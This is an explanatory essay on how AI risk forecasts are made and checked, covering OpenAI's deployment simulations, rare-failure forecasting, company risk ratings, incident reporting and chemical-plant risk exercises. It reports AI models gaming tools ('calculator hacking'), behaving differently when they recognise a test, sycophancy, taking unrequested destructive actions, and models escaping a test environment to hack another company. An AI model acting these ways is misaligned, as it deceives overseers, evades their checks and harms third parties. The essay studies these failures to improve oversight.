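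The full error is the product of the two ratios, so they can cancel each other out. For the largest errors, including calculator hacking, most of the gap came from the environment. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulator, the worst of the 20 errors would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this.

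The diagnosis is plausible because a model's habit of misusing a browser depends on the browser behaving normally. It is also better supported than AECL's diagnosis of the Therac-25, since the extra simulation reproduced the shortfall. But only a new forecast, checked after another release, can show that the repair worked.

The simulator does not explain all of the forecast error, because the rates of misbehaviour also drift while a model is in service. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI causes some of this variation by changing a model's standing instructions after release. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations rather than conversations from a long period.

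Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence that the method can discover new misbehaviour. The team's automatic search found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so the search would have caught it before release. However, the team already knew about it, and it was the most common form of misalignment in that model. For GPT-5.4, a search of the real conversations after release found no new type of misbehaviour. The team had calculated that its sample could reliably reveal anything that happened more than about once in 35,000 turns, assuming the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

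### What the comparison leaves out

The same grader produced the forecast and the outcome, which makes the two comparable but hides any error they share. If the grader detects only half of all hateful replies and the true rate is 40 per 100,000, the forecast and the outcome can both be 20, and the study will record a perfect forecast even though both numbers are wrong. The study therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its own grader's results. OpenAI validated the graders for earlier reports, but they are imperfect, and it has since acknowledged that its grader for fabricated facts raises a relatively large number of false alarms.

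Several of the dishonesty categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was untrue. If a later model stops writing down such indications, the forecast and observed rates will both fall even if the behaviour continues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

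The study also left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, users who had opted out of sharing data, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, and anything with a file attached. Models have more power to act in some of those settings than in ordinary chats. Each simulation also stopped after one reply, so it couldn't show problems that develop gradually over a conversation. The team simulated several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

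The largest gap in these forecasts is rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it, but a service that handled a billion would produce about 100 such failures.

Only OpenAI has the conversations needed to run the full method, so the team also tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with older models in 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Predictions based on the public chats correctly identified which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. An independent auditor could learn something from public chats, but not much about a small change.

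### Models that recognise a test

A safety test can forecast how often a model will misbehave in use only if the model behaves the same way in the test. If a model misbehaves once in 100 ordinary requests but once in 1,000 when it suspects it is being tested, the test will give a rate ten times too low. A larger test would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise various tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test or about how someone might grade or monitor it.

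| Conversations | Copy identifies a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
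| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column measures what a model can work out when asked. This is less concerning than what the other two columns measure, because exam questions are easy to recognise and a model can recognise one without behaving any differently. But in the tests for scheming and reward hacking, models often thought about grading, and an automatic monitor judged that these thoughts often influenced what they did. In the simulations, such thoughts were as rare as in real use. This is the best argument for deployment simulation, and it holds even if the forecasts are mediocre.

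The advantage may be shrinking. In September 2026, OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding work with newer models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so Astra might be more suspicious in real work too. OpenAI puts more weight on another check, in which a judge had to pick the real task from a pair and chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. (A perfect simulation would score 50%.)

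Ordinary tests have been worse at forecasting misbehaviour. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra for deception. Astra mentioned that this might be a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which is meant to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request for instructions to make a poison 9,999 times and answer it once. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call that one-in-10,000 chance the request's elicitation probability. They can calculate it for a particular sentence from the probabilities the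 model gives each word, even if the model never produces that sentence in the test.

Small probabilities add up. If 100,000 people each send a request with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance that at least one gets the harmful answer is about 63%. The danger often lies in a few unusually effective requests, however, and a larger crowd of users will find more effective ones. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

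−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten most effective requests in a small test, then extend it to larger numbers.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. As n grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000, −log p (in base 10) falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Each further tenfold increase in n should again cut it by a third, to 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000. The most effective request in 100,000 should therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the best request in the test.

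To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances, such as chlorine gas. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the most effective request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict 90,000.

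The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the requests instead of a line to the most effective ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It also forecast too low, the more dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

In a more realistic version of the test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but the probabilities were also much higher, which leaves less room for a large error. The method correctly predicted three times out of four whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

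These results have limited relevance to a real release. The requests for the test and for the check came from the same generator, so the study shows only that the method works for a larger number of similar requests. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and people put a new model to new uses. The check also covered at most a thousandfold increase, while popular models answer billions of requests a day. The researchers expect the trend to continue, but nobody has tested it at that scale. Butler and Finelli criticised the same kind of extrapolation in forecasts of software reliability.

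Estimating a tiny probability by repeated sampling takes a great many replies, so later researchers have tried to reduce the number needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to measure the risk of each request, then uses extreme-value theory to estimate the chance that the worst of n new requests will cross a danger threshold. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong in deployment simulation, then correcting for the oversampling. Oversampling would still miss a failure that arises only when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, and some estimates of catastrophic harm concern that kind of failure.

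### What happened to the later forecasts?

OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts but has been slower to publish outcomes. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card*, released with the model in April 2026, forecast that about 56 in 100,000 turns would break the company's rule on harassment. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its estimates sometimes contained "significant biases".

Nobody has been able to check those figures fairly. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that it had changed its simulation software so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the forecasts. It promised to prioritise such checks in future.

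The July forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000 turns, less than a sixth of the April forecast for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new software, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the drop must therefore come from the change in measurement rather than from better behaviour. The study's method requires researchers to grade the real conversations exactly as they graded the simulated ones, which will be hard for a company that keeps improving its tools unless it also keeps the old ones running.

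OpenAI checked the new simulator against GPT-5.5 by simulating that model on its own past conversations. The median error factor was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. This is evidence that the simulator is now more faithful, but it isn't a forecast, because GPT-5.5 was already in use. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. That result needs checking more than most, because the forecast for GPT-5.4 included only one case for every 21 in real use.

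Among the later forecasts, the closest to a success was about use by OpenAI's own staff. In the July simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions in coding work, such as deleting stored data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. This too was only partly a forecast, since some of the simulated conversations came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

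In September, OpenAI forecast that GPT-6 Astra would take such actions about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, based on 34 flagged cases compared with 73 in 54,218 simulated tasks. The sections of that system card on harmful content and alignment don't compare the July forecasts for ChatGPT with how GPT-5.6 Sol later behaved. OpenAI had also changed its measure again, increasing the kinds of misalignment its monitor tracks from six to 11.

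## Can estimates of severe AI risk be checked?

OpenAI's deployment simulations forecast misbehaviour that is common enough to count. AI safety policies are mainly about much rarer events, such as terrorists making a biological weapon with a model's help, or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Developers rarely estimate how often these events will happen. Before a release, they usually say that the model lacks some dangerous capability or that a risk is "low".

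### What developers claim

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would call for stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. Most companies define them in words. xAI's August 2025 policy includes a number, requiring its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions, but this safety target for a test doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

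The table gives recent claims from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR uses "rogue deployment" to mean a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission.

| Claim | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 cannot "functionally substitute" for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | A team without such an expert develops one using the model, or a later test shows that it could |
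| The risk of the model helping people make known weapons is "low, but still not negligible" | Anthropic | An attack using such a weapon, though one attack could happen even if the risk was low |
| Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | OpenAI | Severe harm involving Astra, with the same difficulty |
| Agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" | METR | Very little, since an agent may be able to do this and never try |
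| Those agents "did not have the means to make them highly robust" | METR | A rogue deployment from that period that survived a serious attempt to stop it |

Claims that a model lacks a capability are the easiest to refute, because one demonstration is enough. But a group that used a model to develop a weapon would keep that use secret, so most of the evidence has to come from tests.

Anthropic's tests leave room for doubt about the first claim. In one exercise, five biologists each worked with an expert in language models on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. The teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few to settle the question, but Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely made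 up for their lack of expertise. It bases its judgement on other weaknesses, including the model's lack of original ideas and its tendency to make mistakes that only experts catch.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Anthropic accepts that its models may do so. Anyone checking an earlier judgement therefore needs the wording that applied at the time. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi now expects AI companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

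### How low is "very low"?

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that its models will act against their developer's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. These ratings have no units, like the probabilities in the Therac-25's fault tree. A 2025 pilot report called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4, and in February 2026 Anthropic argued that it was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, still rated the risk "very low" for Claude Fable 5.

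Suppose Anthropic's "very low" means a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and a critic thinks the true risk is one in 100. A decade without a catastrophe would barely help decide between the two estimates, because its probability is 99.9% if Anthropic is right and about 90% if the critic is right. A catastrophe would favour the critic's estimate by 100 to one, but the purpose of estimating the risk is to help prevent a catastrophe.

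The rating's components may be easier to check than the total. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divided misalignment into known kinds, unknown kinds that affect a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular circumstances. For each, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm safeguards would not prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic treats the other two threats, automated research and chemical and biological weapons, less formally.

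In an invented example, multiplying a 2% chance of hidden misalignment, a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe and a 5% chance that the safeguards would fail gives a risk of one in 10,000. Anthropic describes the components in words, calling broad unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and its harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". thezvi disputes the second judgement, because broad misalignment can stay unknown only if Anthropic's checks have already missed it, so those checks would probably not limit the harm either. If so, the components aren't independent, and multiplying them this way underestimates the risk.

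In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research as very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the original evidence alone, but evidence that emerged after the model's release indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. The rating may therefore have been right even though the argument for it was weak.

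METR agreed with the "very low but not negligible" risk rating for Opus 4.6, but it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks of heavy use could well reveal an unexpected ability, but they provide much less evidence about an action that a model would take only in rare circumstances.

Some tests have also become too easy to be useful. By August 2026, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

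### METR's assessment of the companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they monitored the agents.

METR also forecast that rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop "in the coming months". It tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. The second assessment could test the forecast if METR measures robustness in the same way, though the test would compare one expert judgement with another.

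The companies had some influence over the report, although they had no right to approve it. They could remove private information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR stands by its conclusions but says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

One well-documented misjudged release involved flattery rather than catastrophic harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and went ahead with the release.

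Users soon found that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas. OpenAI said that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and restored an earlier version. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

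The tests didn't measure sycophancy, so their good results were no evidence about it. The user trial was misleading, since people often like being flattered. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its scores were good. It later told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that the episode had shown it could withdraw a model quickly.

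OpenAI corrected this mistake within days because so many people could see it. A model that helped one person in ten million plan an attack would not draw as many complaints.

### Did OpenAI's models reach "Critical"?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated Sol's hacking ability "High", one level below "Critical". Under its policy, a Critical rating would have required it to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

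Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several safety experts thought the models had crossed the policy's threshold. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said "a plain reading of it would say yes". But Johnson pointed out a possible defence. The policy refers to attacks using unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case may not have been severe enough.

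That defence applies to only half of the definition. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Severity isn't part of this condition, although people could still argue about what counts as novel or hardened.

OpenAI has not changed Sol's rating. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed Sol as High and said that the company could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI made Astra the first model rated Critical. One argument for keeping Sol at High is that the unreleased model may have done the hardest parts of the attack. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident is weak evidence about the risk from the product people were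 using. But the thresholds are based on what a model can do, so good safeguards don't justify a lower capability rating.

The case for releasing Astra relied partly on test results. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to stop the requests Astra doesn't refuse, about one in 12. In another test, based on the July incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but OpenAI designed the test after that failure and trained Astra with its lessons in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

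OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's policy defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack causing $10 billion in damage would therefore not contradict the claim that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

### Anthropic's revised ratings

On 14 August 2026, three weeks after the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and senior employees disagreed about the change. Because the ratings have no numbers attached, readers cannot tell how much the estimated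 risk rose.

Some of these incidents involved Anthropic's own models. According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review. Reports of serious AI incidents rarely include both the number of incidents and the number of opportunities for them to occur. If each of the 141,006 was a separate test run, the rate was about one in 47,000, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. This rate comes from tests of hacking ability, so it can't be applied to ordinary use.

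Anthropic also raised an earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's February report had rated the risk "very low" without considering these platforms. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as "low".

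The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for misuse, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

If the search would have caught every case, the rule of three implies a misuse rate below about one contractor in 17,000. That limit is not very reassuring, because people who want to build a biological weapon are probably much rarer. The gap in the safeguards is the stronger evidence against the February rating, and Anthropic could discover it without anyone being harmed. The company concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which is close to NASA's idea of unknown and underappreciated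 risk.

### What incident databases count

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs a tracker that uses language models to sort these reports by cause, type of risk and severity.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared the tracker's classifications with those of two human experts, who each read reports of ten incidents. The experts often disagreed about how serious the harm was. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models scored at least as high against the experts' final, agreed ratings. If experts disagree this much, a count of "severe" incidents depends heavily on who rates them.

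Databases also differ in what they include. The OECD's monitor lists hazards as well as actual harm. It logged the news of Anthropic's August risk report as an "incident or hazard" under the title *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). Its count therefore depends partly on whether companies publish their concerns.

News reports of incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because they rarely include how much people were using the system. AI companies have this information but seldom publish it alongside their incidents. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found reports from Anthropic and OpenAI about people misusing their models. The reports include figures for banned accounts but don't show how common misuse is.

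For some severe risks, even full usage data would not be enough to check an estimate. The relevant exposure for biological weapons is the number of people who want to build one and have access to the model, and nobody can count those people.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

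- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

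Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A break-in that hurt nobody and did no more than $1 billion in damage would therefore be reportable only if it involved the kind of deception the law lists as reportable. From 2027 the state will publish anonymous yearly summaries.

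The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more detail from companies that sign it. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reports must include details such as the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. Neither the code nor the Californian law requires companies to report how much a model was used.

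Both also require companies to set thresholds, but neither requires a numerical risk estimate. The code, as quoted by METR, requires risk levels to be "measurable" and based on capabilities, and companies "may additionally" use risk estimates. A company can therefore comply with both without publishing anything that could be checked against later incident counts.

### Putting numbers on the risk

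Some researchers want to replace verbal ratings with the methods engineers use for reactors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a way to do this. Assessors trace how a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools could each lead to harm in society. They then assign each path a range of likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. This would at least give others a list of scenarios to compare with later incidents.

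*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack and succeed, and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models standing in for them, supply these figures based on an AI system's scores in tests of hacking ability.

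Here is a simplified model of the same kind, with invented numbers, for criminals who break into companies and demand money:

| | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group per year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 4% | 6% |
| Successful attacks per year | 200 | 540 |
| Damage per year, at $1 million each | $200 million | $540 million |

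An attack's chance of success is the product of three probabilities. Without AI, attackers get in 20% of the time, reach something valuable in 50% of those cases and get paid in 40% of those, which makes 4%. AI raises the first two figures to 25% and 60% but doesn't change the third, so the chance of success rises to 6%. Overall, AI adds $340 million in damage a year.

The experts will be unsure about each figure. Suppose AI could increase the number of groups by 0% to 50%, and could multiply the attacks per group and the chance of success by 1.1 to 2.5 each. The added damage would then range from $42 million, if every factor is at its lowest, to about $1.7 billion, if every factor is at its highest. All the extremes are unlikely to occur together, so SaferAI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks a plausible value for each factor and multiplies them, which shows how likely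 each total is.

A developer could compare the result with a risk threshold, which limits the risk itself rather than a model's capabilities. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. If one successful attack in 10,000 causes $1 billion in damage, the yearly chance of at least one such attack rises from 2.0% without the AI model to 5.3% with it. If the limit is an increase of one percentage point, the developer can't release the model until its safeguards prevent about 70% of the added attacks.

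People could check several parts of this model without waiting for a billion-dollar attack. Insurers and security companies already record attacks and losses, so they could test the predictions of 9,000 attempts a year and a 6% success rate. It is harder to decide how much of any increase AI caused, because nobody can observe the same year without AI.

### Is a number better than a word?

A range, such as one in 100 to one in 10,000, is a more honest way to state an estimate of severe AI risk than a single number or a phrase like "very low", provided that people keep the range when they repeat the estimate. A single number can make a guess look like a measurement. "Very low" may be just as much of a guess, and readers can't tell what probability it means.

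Attackers also adapt, so past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones. This matters less for cybercrime, where analysts see enough attacks each year to notice a change and correct their figures. It is a serious problem for new biological weapons, because there are hardly any past cases. A model of that risk would depend almost entirely on expert opinion, and adding estimates from language models might just repeat the experts' mistakes.

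A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose figures that keep its estimated risk under the limit. Capability thresholds have a similar weakness, since companies write and interpret them too. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. They recommend that, until risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds be used to set capability thresholds, and that release decisions rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

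## Why do the estimates miss?

Analysts can find out why risk estimates go wrong by having several teams assess the same plant and comparing their answers, which is quicker than waiting for accidents. European researchers have run three such exercises on chemical plants.

### Same plant, different answers

In the first exercise, from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams assessed an ammonia store, and their answers differed enormously. Aniello Amendola and colleagues published the overall results in 1992. One group planned to separate differences between teams from differences between methods by running its software in a quick mode and a detailed mode, while a Dutch ministry ran the quick mode independently, according to the European Union's research database CORDIS. But Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, note that the organisers could not trace the causes of the differences in enough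 detail.

A second exercise, the ASSURANCE project of 1998 to 2001, tried to find those causes. Seven teams assessed an ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten pressurised tanks, and arms for unloading ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the plant once, and then worked separately, each with its own methods. Six teams calculated frequencies for the same 11 accidents. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared their results.

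Some of the disagreement came from assumptions that had little to do with risk, such as the length of one pipe, which the teams had put at anywhere from 10 to 900 metres. The organisers therefore fixed details such as pipe lengths and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

| Accident | First round | With shared assumptions |
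|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 615 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues say that the second round reduced the spread to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's arm. But in their figures, a wide gap also remained for the ship's arm, and the disagreement about the truck's tank grew.

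Most of the gap for the truck's arm comes from one team, which split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Databases had figures only for the first cause, so the team had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest. But its estimate isn't necessarily the worst, because it may have been the only team to take the other causes seriously.

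The teams also disagreed about consequences. Their estimates of how far a deadly concentration of ammonia would spread if a ship's tank ruptured ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres. This was partly because their figures for how much of the spilled ammonia would evaporate varied from 8% to 60%.

In the third exercise, participants reviewed an existing assessment of a Hungarian plant, with some details altered, instead of making their own. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) found that opinions still varied as much as in the earlier exercises. For the worst accident, the rupture of a tank wagon full of sulphur dioxide, the reviewers preferred a frequency about 100 times higher than the original. The consultant who supplied the original figures replied that some of the reviewers' proposals were quite unrealistic.

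Rae and colleagues report that across the European exercises, estimates for the same event commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and in the worst case by a factor of a million.

Disagreement between teams limits how accurate their estimates can be. If one estimate is a million times another, at least one is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, whatever the true rate is. Both are wrong by a factor of 1,000 if the true rate lies midway between them on a logarithmic scale. For the truck's arm, at least one team was wrong by a factor of 118 or more, even after the teams had agreed on the assumptions. The teams' own error ranges don't solve the problem. In an older European reliability exercise, which Lauridsen and colleagues cite, each team's range was much narrower than the spread between teams.

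The problem is probably somewhat less severe in practice than in the exercises, because a real assessor could ask the plant's staff how long a pipe is. The exercises also covered only chemical plants.

### A list of 78 flaws

Rae and colleagues reject the common claim that a risk assessment's total is accurate enough to support correct decisions. But an inaccurate total can still be good enough if it is far below the safety target.

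They then compiled 78 flaws that can spoil an assessment and sorted them into four levels, with the worst first.

| Level | What is wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | The record is too incomplete for anyone to check | No description of the methods or of the system's boundary |
| 2. Invalid | The flaws outweigh the uncertainty under study | Leaving out software, human error or natural disasters |
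| 3. Valid but inaccurate | The flaws are about as large as that uncertainty | Wrongly assuming independence; careless use of expert opinion |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent people can still disagree | Disputed data; suspected causes of harm that nobody can confirm |

To check that analysts make these mistakes, they searched nine published reviews of risk assessments for the listed flaws and found all but two. The list doesn't show how common each flaw is or how much error it causes. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, consider the most serious problems to be finding hazards, defining scenarios and obtaining failure rates.

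### What the analysts leave out

Hazards are hard to find because no test can show that a list of them is complete. Rae and colleagues describe a study by Suokas and Pyy, who compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the accidents and incidents of the following years. Many of the hazards that turned up in operation were missing from the analyses. The analysts were best at foreseeing physical failures and worst at management and design problems.

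Jack Crawford, who assessed weapon systems in Britain and Australia for 17 years, argues in *What's Wrong with the Numbers?* (2001) that the estimates miss partly because probabilistic risk assessment encourages analysts to assume that a system fails only when a component does. He once reviewed a design for an anti-tank mine that, in certain conditions, would have killed soldiers who were laying it exactly as instructed.

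In *From Our Readers*, a reply to Crawford, Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002) accept that most assessments cover only whether a system runs, not whether it does its job. An air conditioner, for example, can run without cooling the room. They consider this a failure to state the assumptions rather than a fault in PRA, and point out that many nuclear assessments do model performance. That is a fair defence, but a regulator who takes the top-level estimate as the total risk is misled whichever explanation is right.

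Software often fails without anything breaking, and analysts have sometimes assumed that it is correct, as AECL did in the Therac-25's fault tree. Before the European rocket Ariane 5 first flew in 1996, its estimated chance of success was 98.5%, or about one failure in 67 launches. The rocket was destroyed about 40 seconds after launch because guidance software carried over from Ariane 4 could not handle its greater horizontal speed. A single failure would be only moderate evidence against the estimate, but the cause is much stronger evidence because the same design would have failed on every such flight.

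George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer and a prominent defender of risk assessment, thinks it can be right to leave software out of a risk estimate because there is no valid model of how often it fails. This is reasonable as long as the analysts disclose the omission wherever they give the overall estimate.

### Two channels and one cause

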